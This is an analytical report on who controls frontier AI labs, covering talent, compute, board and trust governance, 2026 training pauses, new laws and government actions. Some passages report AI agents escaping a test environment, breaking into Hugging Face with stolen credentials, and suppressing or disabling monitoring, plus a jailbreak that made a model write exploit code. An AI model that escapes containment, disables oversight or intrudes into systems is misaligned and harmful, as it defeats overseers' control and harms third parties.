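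Mistral is an unusually clear case of inherited know-how, which was enough to build a good small model but has not been enough to reach the frontier. The founders of xAI had no stronger a record in language models than Mistral's, but xAI had far more money for chips and got closer to the lead. It has since slipped back, despite having more chips than ever.

### Who built DeepSeek?

DeepSeek is the hardest case for the lineage view, because it made one of the best reasoning models of early 2025 with hardly anyone from the firms that hired early. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) looked up everyone named on DeepSeek's first five papers. They used OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research that records the institutions researchers give when they publish. In June 2026 the Hoover Institution published an update that added two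 more papers.

| | April 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
| Only ever at Chinese institutions | 111 (55 per cent) | 145 (54 per cent) |
| Ever at a US institution | 49 (24 per cent) | 80 (30 per cent) |
| Median citations | 249 | 681 |

Of the 49 researchers in the first study who had an American affiliation, 31 had it for only a year. Their records list 65 American institutions. Google was the only one of these that had hired early, and only one of the 49 researchers had been affiliated with it.

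The 31 people who worked on all five DeepSeek papers were not beginners, however. They had a median of 501 citations each, compared with 338 for the 265 people listed as authors on OpenAI's o1 report, although a few very famous researchers made OpenAI's mean much higher. DeepSeek's core team also had more foreign experience than its other staff. In the update, only ten of the 31 had spent their whole careers at Chinese institutions.

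Researchers who made their careers in China could still have links to the early hirers, since Baidu is Chinese and Microsoft has long trained researchers at a lab in Beijing. Zegart and Johnston found few companies among the authors' institutions, but they would have missed anyone who worked at a company without publishing.

The data also seem to mix up people with the same name. Some supposed DeepSeek authors have links to Pfizer, Amgen and a children's hospital. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, appears in the data as having moved between China and the United States, although accounts of his life place his studies and career in China. Such errors mostly add foreign affiliations, so the true share with purely Chinese careers is probably higher than 54 per cent. The count also includes people who were not researchers. About a quarter of the people credited on one major paper labelled data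 or worked on business and compliance.

DeepSeek still depended on work the early hirers had published, above all the Transformer. But its staff mostly learned to use that work at Chinese universities, most often the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Peking University. By the 2020s, a lab could hire capable researchers who had never met anyone involved in the deals of 2012 to 2015.

### The Chinese compute gap

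Chinese labs might do better with more chips. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) examines one of China's largest AI data centres, built by Huawei in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye counted the cooling units in satellite photographs, since every watt a chip uses ends up as heat. Four buildings had enough cooling for 286 megawatts of computing equipment. They saw steam and moving fans that suggested three were running, and they expected the fourth to start by December.

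The two researchers then used Huawei's sales to estimate which chips filled the buildings. They estimated that there were about 105,000 of its 910C chips, each equal to about three quarters of an H100, and 8,000 older ones. Together these equal 81,000 H100s, with a 90 per cent range of 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2 has about 14 times that capacity. Even at the top of the range, Horinger would have only about an eighth of the capacity of Colossus 2.

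Only two of the other Chinese sites they reviewed were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. However, James (2026) reported in *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* that Z.ai had finished a much bigger site using only Chinese chips. With chips as efficient as Horinger's, a full gigawatt would power the equivalent of almost 400,000 H100s. But Z.ai had switched on only part of the site, so both accounts could be true.

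China has plenty of electricity but too few good chips. Huawei will make roughly a twenty-fifth as much computing capacity as Nvidia, according to Somala and Bye (2026) in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* They blame export controls for much of the gap. Fast memory is the main shortage at present, but not the only one. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory in 2028, it would produce only about 11 per cent as much computing capacity as Nvidia. In September 2026 Huawei postponed selling its AI chips around the world because it could not meet demand in China (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*).

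A single data centre is a poor measure of what a lab can use, since Horinger probably serves many customers and Chinese labs can rent computers abroad. But with a gap this large, it is hard to blame DeepSeek's ranking on its staff. Moonshot has the same handicap, so its 46 points are arguably a better result than Meta's 50 or less.

### Was early hiring ever enough, or ever necessary?

Early hiring was not enough by itself. Even Google lost its lead to OpenAI while it still employed many of its best-known researchers.

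It is harder to say whether a lab could reach the top without any of the early hires. OpenAI had Sutskever and Anthropic had Amodei. Moonshot and DeepSeek had no early hire among their founders and have not reached the top, possibly for lack of chips. The best evidence that a lab could is xAI, which came close in August 2026, though it relied heavily on people Google had hired at other times.

Google's success is weak evidence that hiring early helped. Google is the only one of the three early hirers with a model among the strongest, and two of the eight other organisations also have one, so the success rates are 33 and 25 per cent. But the eight are in the table partly because they did well. If 50 organisations without an early lab made a serious attempt, their success rate was 4 per cent, and three early hirers with the same chance would have produced at least one success about 12 per cent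 of the time. If only 20 tried, those figures rise to 10 and 27 per cent. Google's wealth may also explain its success, since it was richer than almost anyone else who tried.

The cases are not independent either, because Google supplied people or chips to several of its rivals. Comparing a firm before and after a change avoids some of these problems. Meta kept its chips in 2025, replaced many of its people and soon had a better model, which suggests that staff mattered a great deal. But it also changed its methods and spent much more on data centres, so its new staff do not deserve all the credit. Meta was paying for recent experience with large language models, which nobody had in 2015.

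## Have the labs' internal safeguards limited those in control?

Internal safeguards have so far placed few limits on the people who control the leading labs. Google never gave DeepMind's founders the independence they asked for, and when OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman, he returned within days. Anthropic's trustees elect most of its directors, but the founders and employees can together overrule the trustees. Threats by staff to leave have often had more effect than formal powers, and the largest such threat, by OpenAI's staff, led to Altman's return.

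### DeepMind's ethics board

DeepMind's founders made an ethics board a condition of the sale to Google in 2014. In 2019 The Economist's magazine *1843* reported that the two companies had signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which would give the board control of any artificial general intelligence (AGI) that DeepMind built. Google would therefore not decide alone how to use it.

This power would begin only once DeepMind had built AGI. Until then, Google kept an owner's usual powers over the lab's budget and products. Google never published the names of the board's members. The safety council that Larry Page had promised, apparently the same body, met only once, at SpaceX in 2015. Two attendees, Elon Musk and Reid Hoffman, were backing OpenAI by the end of that year.

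The founders also tried to loosen Google's ownership. After Alphabet became Google's parent company in 2015, they discussed making DeepMind a separate Alphabet company, and later a "global interest company" with a legal form like a nonprofit's. They told staff about the plan in 2017. In May 2021, the Wall Street Journal reported that Google had called off the talks that year and that a council made up mostly of Google executives would review the ethics of DeepMind's work.

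DeepMind was in a poor position to insist. It lost £477 million in 2019, and Alphabet wrote off £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debt. The founders could have resigned, but they would have had to leave its software and computers behind and find someone else to cover costs that large. They had the most bargaining power before the sale, when Facebook also wanted to buy the company, and they used it to get a promise that they could later do little to enforce.

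### OpenAI's directors dismiss Altman

OpenAI's nonprofit board had much stronger legal powers. Investors could not remove its directors, and the directors could remove the chief executive. On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors (Ilya Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner) dismissed Altman, writing that he had not been "consistently candid" with them.

Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft (Fortune, 2026). Sutskever regretted his vote and signed their letter. Altman returned after four days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*); only D'Angelo stayed.

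Microsoft made the threat credible. It already supplied OpenAI's compute and had a licence to its technology, and it had offered jobs to Altman and his colleagues, so hundreds of people could move together. Many employees also had money at stake, because OpenAI was arranging for them to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. The letter is therefore poor evidence of how many of them thought Altman was right.

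The directors also explained themselves badly. They gave staff few details, and the staff letter accused them of saying that destroying the company could be consistent with its mission. They might have kept more support if they had prepared their case and found a permanent successor in advance.

It is less clear whether the crisis tested a safety measure. Fortune reports that safety concerns were part of the reason for the dismissal, but a law firm's 2024 review concluded that a breakdown in trust, not concern about product safety, caused the dismissal. The directors might have got more support if they had been stopping a dangerous release, or less, since a delay would also have cost staff money.

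Fortune compares OpenAI's old structure to Ben & Jerry's, an ice cream maker whose board kept some independence after Unilever bought the company. When Ben & Jerry's moved to stop sales in Israeli-occupied territory, several US states withdrew almost $1 billion of pension money from Unilever. An expert interviewed by Fortune called the arrangement ill-considered, because the directors could do great damage and the owner could not easily remove them. The same objection applies to any board strong enough to stop an AI lab. But unlike Ben & Jerry's staff, who could not take the brand with them if they left, OpenAI's staff could take much of the lab's value to Microsoft.

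### The OpenAI Foundation

Since the October 2025 restructuring, the OpenAI Foundation has been able to appoint and remove all the directors of OpenAI's business. The foundation's safety and security committee can stop the release of a model. On safety questions, the business's directors must consider the mission and not shareholders' financial interests.

These powers are clearer than the old board's in one respect, because the committee can block a release without dismissing anyone. Staff might not threaten to resign over a delay of a few weeks. But at first the two boards had nearly the same members, so the Foundation's directors were mostly supervising themselves.

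The Foundation has not had a public fight with management like the one in 2023. If it did, it would face the same difficulty as before, because staff who disagreed could leave for another lab. There are now more labs they could join, and those labs have more compute.

### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's founders designed their own safeguard before OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes an independent body of five people who have no financial interest in the company and choose some of its directors. The trust's lawyers explained in Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) that it is a "purpose trust", which serves a stated aim rather than holding property for particular people, as an ordinary trust does. The trustees would at first choose one of the five directors, then two more as time passed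 or as Anthropic raised more money.

The trust has had the right to elect four of seven directors since February 2026, according to Zinner (2026) in *Anthropic After the IPO*. One of the four seats needs additional approval. The trustees choose their own successors by majority vote and serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit. They must notify a board committee before appointing a new trustee. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the sister of its chief executive, sits on that committee, according to Reuters, as cited in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*.

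In practice, the trust's directors seem to have had a majority for only about a month. The fourth of them, Vas Narasimhan, joined on 14 April 2026, and another, Jay Kreps, resigned in May. Kreps's seat was still empty in early October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. That left three directors elected by the trust and three others, including Dario and Daniela Amodei, and Dario Amodei could break ties as chief executive.

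The trustees also know less about AI safety than one might expect. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October, lists AI safety first among the kinds of expertise trustees should have. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher, was one of the first trustees but left in 2024. The four in office when Anthropic filed were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a health charity; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; the economist Ben Bernanke; and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. Mowshowitz concludes that the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety.

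### The founders' share

When Anthropic listed its shares, it added a second centre of power by giving its seven co-founders 50.1 per cent of the general vote through a single Class F share, which pays them nothing. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that selling more stock to the public cannot dilute this share, and that if most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote it, its votes divide in the same proportions as the public's. In that case, the majority of the public vote decides the outcome.

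Four founders who agree can therefore decide any general shareholder vote that needs a simple majority, and could do so even if they owned very little of the company. The seven have about 240 million ordinary shares each, together roughly 10 to 13 per cent of Anthropic. Each has pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity, which would leave them with 2 or 3 per cent between them. Without the Class F share, they would also be giving away most of their votes.

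The share disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in the founders' company for 90 days. The founders can also name ranked successors in confidence (Dina, 2026, *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*), so outsiders may not know who is next in line. After the share disappears, directors will serve three-year terms, with about a third of the seats up for election each year, so a hostile buyer would need several years to replace the board.

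### Who can overrule whom at Anthropic?

| Decision | Who makes it | Main limit on them |
|---|---|---|
| Electing four of the seven directors | The trustees | Founders and employees together can overrule the trust |
| Electing the other three | The founders, through Class F | The public decides if most founders cannot agree |
| Choosing new trustees | The existing trustees | They must notify a board committee first |
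| Training and releasing models | Managers | The board can replace the chief executive |
| Certain protections in the company's charter | Employees, through Class E | They vote only on these matters |

Anthropic's trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). If they objected to a release, they would have to persuade or replace directors, who could then instruct or dismiss the managers. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026, translated from the Wall Street Journal) describes the trust as able to block important decisions, under terms that Anthropic had not disclosed. The two accounts may be compatible, because Anthropic's charter requires it to warn the trustees before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else.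 The warning would give them time to act through the board.

Critics have long doubted that the trust could survive a serious dispute. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* suggested that shareholders might be able to overrule or abolish it. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* later found that the charter set voting thresholds for changing the trust, but the concern remained. In June 2026, before the listing, Fortune reported that a large enough majority of investors could end the trust. In the September charter, loops found no way to do so without the trust's consent, but guessed that the unpublished trust agreement contained one.

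Mowshowitz reads the October filing as letting the founders overrule the trust if employees agree. The power to overrule the trust therefore appears to have moved from investors to people inside the company. This protects Anthropic from shareholders who want faster profits, but it does much less to restrain the founders, who hired the employees whose support they would need. If the trust's directors dismissed Dario Amodei and most staff sided with him, the staff might be able to reverse the decision by voting, whereas OpenAI's staff had to threaten to resign to reverse a similar decision in 2023.

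A good argument for giving the founders this much power is that they took the risks of AI seriously before most of the industry, and public shareholders might well have replaced them with people who cared less. But the trust was supposed to help if the founders' judgement failed, and a safeguard that relies on their good judgement doesn't help in that case.

Suppliers have some power over Anthropic that these votes don't reflect. Their contracts govern when the company can draw some of its financing and what happens if it doesn't pay rent. Zinner notes that having these rights is not evidence that any supplier has used them to pressure the company.

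### When staff restrained a firm

The best-known case of AI staff restraining their employer involved Project Maven, Google's contract to help the US military analyse drone footage. In 2018 about 4,000 employees signed a letter asking Google to stop, and about a dozen resigned. That June, Google said it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019, and it published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons.

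The protest worked partly because giving in cost Google little. The contract was reportedly worth about $15 million at first, although Google had hoped for much more military work later. Losing even a few dozen good researchers could have cost more. The staff changed what Google did but did not stop the project, because the Pentagon gave the work to other companies.

Google's concession did not last either. DeepMind's founders had asked for a ban on military use when they sold the company. In 2024 nearly 200 people at Google DeepMind, about 5 per cent of its staff, signed a letter against military contracts, Time reported. In February 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons, and Demis Hassabis was one of the two executives who announced the change. By then defence work had become more lucrative and competing labs were doing it. Google had also shown it was willing to dismiss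 staff over protests, firing about 50 people in 2024 after they opposed a contract with Israel.

Staff who are hard to replace can also put pressure on a company by leaving, as Anthropic's founders did at OpenAI. Several safety researchers left OpenAI in the year after Altman's return, and some joined Anthropic. Such departures give a competitor more people who care about safety, but leave fewer people at the old employer who will object.

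Being hard to replace helped Google's staff stop the company's work on Project Maven, and it let OpenAI's staff bring Sam Altman back. Staff can therefore check whoever they disagree with, whether that is a chief executive or a board trying to control one. They are most likely to succeed when many of them agree and have other jobs to go to. They are a less reliable check on a risky project that would make all of them richer.

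### If AI does more of the research

Staff will lose some of this power if a lab can carry on without them. According to Anthropic's figures from June 2026, cited in *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code that went into the company's software, and a typical engineer was producing about eight times as much code a day as in 2024.

Those figures do not mean that labs can do without their engineers. If 70 per cent of a lab's engineers resigned and the rest each still produced eight times as much as in 2024, the lab would produce more than twice what it did then. But its competitors have become faster too, so its output would have fallen by 70 per cent relative to theirs, and the engineers' threat to leave would be as strong as before.

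Employees' leverage weakens only if a lab's output stops depending on how many people it employs. If 5 per cent of a lab's work still depended on head count, losing 70 per cent of its staff would reduce its output by 3.5 per cent. A chief executive with enough chips and a few loyal engineers could then ignore a letter signed by nearly everyone else. In the meantime, the few people who choose research directions or have access to the models' weights could gain influence while most of their colleagues lose it.

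Employees' votes at Anthropic may partly make up for this, because a person's vote does not depend on how hard they are to replace. But only employees can vote, so a company that needs fewer people could have fewer voters. Some staff are already looking for support outside their companies. In July 2026 Ben Mann, who helped start Anthropic but has no say over the founders' share, and other industry insiders signed a letter to the US government.

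### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both chose to slow some of their work in 2026. OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of its reinforcement learning on 18 August, according to Axios (August 2026) in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*. In a second, broader pause from 20 September to 1 October, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models while it dealt with a research model that had gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI (November 2026) writes in *Managing frontier AI risk* that frontier training now has no live internet connection and that a central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

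On 30 November, ten days after Anthropic (2026) announced that its share sale had closed, Dario Amodei said the company would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. The pause did not follow an incident. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that the company would spend the time on security and alignment. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to speed up its own capabilities research.

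*Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (AI Futures Project, December 2026) gives a median estimate that the six-week training delay would put off dangerous capabilities by two to three days, or one day for every two to three weeks of delay. The estimate comes from a model and could be wrong by a good deal. A small effect is plausible, however, because Anthropic is continuing its smaller experiments and other labs can keep training. The delay may still be useful if it leads to better security or to methods that other labs copy.

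These pauses are evidence that a lab's leaders can slow down when they want to, even with very large compute bills, but not that anyone can make them do so. Amodei could announce a delay so soon after the listing without fearing a shareholder revolt because the founders control the general vote. That control also lets him and his colleagues decide when the delay ends, unless the trust's directors object.

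Anthropic had promised investors less than this. Mowshowitz reads its October filing as committing the company to let outside evaluators work inside it, but making any further slowdown depend on the whole industry taking part. A lab that stops alone risks losing customers and staff to its competitors, so even a chief executive who wants a longer pause has a reason to wait for a rule that binds the other labs too.

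## Can outsiders hold a few labs to account?

Governments can investigate and fine the leading AI labs, and in June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to take its two newest models offline within hours. But most of the new laws only make labs disclose what they are doing, and officials still depend on the labs for much of their information. The June order also relied on evidence that Anthropic disputed and on a use of export law that no court had tested.

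### Who is left to check the labs?

Inspecting and criticising frontier models takes much the same skills as building them, so the labs' hiring could leave too few people to act as inspectors and critics. In *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)*, Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues (2021) traced 60,701 researchers through 786,118 papers and found that 8 per cent had moved to industry. Deep learning researchers and those with more citations were more likely to move. Compared with similar researchers who stayed, those who moved at first gained more citations for their work, but this advantage faded the longer they spent in industry.

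A loss of 8 per cent is modest, but it fell most heavily on people who could have judged a frontier lab's claims. The figure is probably an undercount, because the data don't capture moves by researchers who stopped publishing when they joined a firm. Jurowetzki and colleagues worry that governments will struggle to regulate AI if private firms hold so much of the expertise.

Gofman and Jin studied only professors in *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship* (2022). Using LinkedIn profiles, they found 211 AI professors who left North American universities fully or partly between 2004 and 2018. Of these, 149 took jobs at companies, 22 of them at Google or DeepMind, and the other 62 founded start-ups. One professor left in 2004, compared with 40 a year in 2017 and 2018.

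Gofman and Jin's main result is that students founded fewer AI start-ups and raised less money when more tenured AI professors had left their university four to six years before they graduated, probably because these students had learned less about AI. Worse teaching could also mean fewer people able to inspect AI labs in future, but Gofman and Jin did not study critics or regulators. Seventy of the 211 professors kept a university post and could go on teaching, though a professor with a second salary from Google may hesitate to criticise the company.

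The early hires cannot explain most of the shift to industry. Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, linked publications to US Census employment records for 42,000 AI researchers. According to the Becker Friedman Institute's summary, 48 per cent of them already worked in industry in 2001, and 68 per cent did by 2019. The 68 per cent is much higher than the 8 per cent figure partly because it includes people who never had a university job. Moves out of universities sped up around 2017, after the main deals.

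Researchers who moved permanently to industry published 65 per cent fewer papers a year and filed many more patents. Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026) estimate in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* that moves to top firms reduce the number of public AI papers by about 1,000 a year. Outsiders rely on published work to check what labs say, so losing these papers makes checking harder, even if few of them would have criticised anyone.

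Hiring by companies is only part of why universities lack AI staff. In a report covered by Inside Higher Ed, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology disputed that an exodus to industry explains the shortage of professors. Toronto created its own shortage when it refused to hire more neural network researchers.

Nobody has counted independent critics directly. Yoshua Bengio remained at a university and became a prominent critic. When Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023, he said he could now discuss AI's dangers without considering the effect on the company. A job in industry can therefore keep experts quiet, but they keep their expertise and can speak publicly if they leave.

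Companies also build nearly all the leading models. Stanford HAI attributed almost 90 per cent of notable models in 2024 to industry, up from 60 per cent in 2023. At the end of 2026, every developer near the top of the Artificial Analysis index is a company. University researchers who want to study a frontier model have to use one that a company has made available, on the company's terms.

Some experts work for governments and independent groups. Anthropic says in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers helped it attack Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours before release. Such testers can be very capable, but they usually need the lab's permission to begin.

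### What the new laws require

Four laws give outsiders firmer rights to information.

| Law | When it applies | What the largest developers must do |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duties since August 2025; enforcement since 2 August 2026 | Document their models and, for the most powerful ones, assess and reduce serious risks and report incidents |
| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers |
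| New York's RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | From the start of 2027 | Meet similar duties and, from 2028, undergo an independent audit every year |

Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* calls SB 53 the first American law to regulate frontier developers. The law lets each lab write its own safety framework, and outsiders have little way of checking whether the lab follows it. The Illinois audits could help. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describes them as the first that any state has required of frontier developers. But auditors will have to come from the same small pool of experts, and if the labs choose and pay them, they will have a reason to be lenient.

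The European Commission has stronger powers. It can evaluate a model, restrict its sale and fine the developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, August 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*). At Anthropic's revenue rate in the third quarter of 2026, a 3 per cent fine would be about $2 billion. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, equal to eight minutes of revenue at that rate.

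The AI Act also exempts research and testing that companies do before putting a model on the market. A lab's most dangerous system may be one it has not released, so the exemption could cover some of the systems that most need inspection.

### California's suit against OpenAI

In July 2026 experimental OpenAI agents escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. He accuses it of misleading the public and developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*.

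Bonta's two main claims are public nuisance and unfair competition, both much older than SB 53. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. He is also seeking civil penalties, according to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026), which relays the Guardian's report.

The Unfair Competition Law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, so the total depends on what a court counts as a violation. Bonta has referred to 80 known incidents involving "loss of control". If each were one violation, the maximum would be $200,000. If the court instead found that OpenAI had misled a million Californians and counted each person as a violation, the maximum would be $2.5 billion. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models could matter more than either sum.

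Much of Bonta's evidence comes from OpenAI. He cites its disclosure that agents it was using internally could suppress monitoring alerts and turn off monitoring. He also cites its later finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. OpenAI says it has published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack, and that the suit singles it out for a problem every major lab has identified.

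OpenAI's openness made the company easier to sue, which could encourage other labs to publish less. Mandatory incident reports reduce that danger, because a lab that hides a serious incident breaks the law. But the reports do not cover everything a lab learns about its models, and labs would find it easiest to stop publishing voluntary research of the kind Bonta quotes.

Several other states are pursuing OpenAI. Florida had sued the company and Sam Altman in June over ChatGPT (PPC Land, 2026). After the attack, 15 states jointly demanded answers from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General). Lawsuits let a state demand internal documents and question executives under oath, which is useful when few outsiders know what happened. But Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI took about two years to reach a verdict, and a lab can train several generations of models in that time.

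### How the US government took Fable and Mythos offline

Export controls worked much faster. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted organisations. On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter barring all foreign nationals from using either model, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

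The cause was a report by researchers at Amazon, an Anthropic shareholder and supplier. They had found a way around Fable's safeguards, a "jailbreak", that got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code to exploit one. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that it had refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both this account and Anthropic's reply that the jailbreak was narrow and revealed only minor flaws.

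Anthropic later tested the method on other models. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the downloadable Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and that every model tested could reproduce the exploit. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a strong interest in the result. But researchers at the Commerce Department's own AI testing centre agreed that Fable's safeguards were extraordinarily strong. That makes it harder to justify withdrawing Fable while leaving the other models available.

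The government relaxed the order in stages. On 26 June it let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos, and on 30 June it lifted the controls, as Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Fable returned on 1 July, after almost 19 days offline. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported method more than 99 per cent of the time but also refused harmless requests more often.

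Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most powerful models, staff to help with testing, and prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department could bring back the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and a request may be enough once officials have shown that they can shut off a model.

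The government's legal case was weaker than its practical power. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that users never receive the model's weights or source code. They send a question to Anthropic's computers and get an answer. The Commerce Department had traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. In its letter, the department also relied on a rule about military intelligence in particular countries, including Russia and China, but it applied the ban to foreigners from every country.

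A company that used Claude sued on 23 June, and the controls ended a week later. Even if a court had ruled against the government, Anthropic would have lost customers in the meantime. It was also preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had good reason to settle quickly.

The order came after months of conflict over Anthropic's refusal to let the military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, so some observers saw it as punishment. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the policy analyst Dean Ball, who could not tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. Christopher Padilla, who ran export controls under President George W. Bush, described the affair to CyberScoop as "ad hoc, transactional policymaking".

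Dario Amodei had himself argued days earlier that governments should be able to block dangerous models, as long as outside assessors had examined them and the rules guarded against political favouritism. Rozenshtein thinks Congress should create such a process. The process could require officials to state their evidence, have independent experts test it within a few days, and apply the same standard to every lab.

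The state therefore has strong control over an American lab that keeps its weights on its own servers, and much weaker control over models that anyone can download. The Commerce Department could switch off Fable for users in Europe, which some politicians there called a "kill switch", but it could not recall copies of Kimi K2.7.

### Is it safer to have only a few labs?

With only a few labs, one government can inspect them all and their leaders can agree on precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) makes a related argument using a mathematical model in which teams compete to build a powerful AI first and can go faster by neglecting safety. In the model, adding teams can make a disaster more likely because each team is more tempted to neglect safety. Korinek and Vipra favour competition but accept that governments might have to sacrifice some of it if AI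 becomes dangerous enough.

Another reason to prefer fewer labs is that each additional lab is another place where a serious accident could happen. If each lab has a 2 per cent chance of a serious accident in a year, and the accidents are independent, the chance of at least one is about 6 per cent with three labs and 18 per cent with ten. A government with 60 inspectors could also send 20 to each of three labs, but only six to each of ten.

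This assumes that labs are equally careful no matter how many there are. A single lab might be more careful because it had no rivals, or less careful because nobody could replace it and its government depended on it. A few labs can also race as hard as many labs would, as Google and OpenAI did after ChatGPT came out.

In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Andy Konwinski objects to letting a handful of companies decide who may work at the frontier. His example is an Anthropic policy that could have secretly worsened Claude's answers to people who seemed to be using it to train competing systems. Anthropic dropped the policy after researchers complained, but Konwinski still objects that the company thought the decision was its to make. He wants a "research commons" in which academics, companies and public bodies share compute, models and staff, so that more people can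 find mistakes.

Microsoft's Satya Nadella warned at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that AI could be a bubble unless its benefits spread well beyond technology companies. He was arguing for wide use more than for many developers, so he would be satisfied if everyone rented the same three models, though Konwinski would not. Microsoft also profits when more companies use AI.

A small group of companies may also capture its regulators, so that the rules suit its own interests. Sacks has accused Anthropic of trying to do this by exaggerating AI's dangers. After the June dispute, Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for jailbreaks, which would score how much a jailbreak helps an attacker, how many tasks it works for, and how easy it is to use and to find. Four companies can agree on a scale quickly, and governments badly need one, but the companies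 would be writing the standard officials use to decide whether to withdraw their products.

Outsiders could better judge the Fable case because they could compare Fable with other developers' models. There are already so few frontier labs that a well-staffed agency could inspect them all. Going from five labs to two would make inspection only a little easier, and would leave the public with fewer comparisons and less choice.

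### Matching the remedy to the cause

If a shortage of talent concentrates control, governments should look at how companies acquire talent. In 2013 American firms generally had to notify regulators only of deals worth more than about $70 million, so Google could buy DNNresearch for $44 million without notifying them. DeepMind cost far more, but it had no product on the market, so regulators doing an ordinary review would have found little competition with Google to protect.

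Korinek and Vipra want regulators to have stronger powers to block purchases of start-ups in advance, because a buyer can absorb a start-up's secrets before anyone undoes the purchase. The rules would also have to cover licensing deals such as Google's with Character.AI, or buyers would use those instead.

Restricting where researchers can work would be worse. Non-compete clauses might have prevented Anthropic's founders from leaving OpenAI to start a rival. Limiting those clauses and adding university posts would spread talent without forcing anyone to stay where they are.

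If capital is the bottleneck, hiring rules will achieve little, because independent researchers still cannot afford to train a frontier model. Governments could give them access to compute, and SB 53 includes a plan for a public computing cluster called CalCompute. But a public fund of $1 billion a year would cover only about 19 days of research compute at the rate Anthropic spent in the first half of 2026. That could pay for a great deal of safety testing and work on new methods, but not for a public competitor to the leading labs. Konwinski accepts that a commons could not match the labs' budgets, and hopes that scarcity would push it towards ideas they overlook.

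Antitrust law can also limit the power of the labs' funders. Korinek and Vipra suggest scrutinising exclusive contracts between labs and cloud companies, and making developers offer similar customers the same access and prices. Europe's Digital Markets Act has similar rules, but they normally apply only after a company has met the Act's size thresholds for three years, which is a long time in AI. Breaking up a lab would do less good, because neither half could easily cover its training costs.

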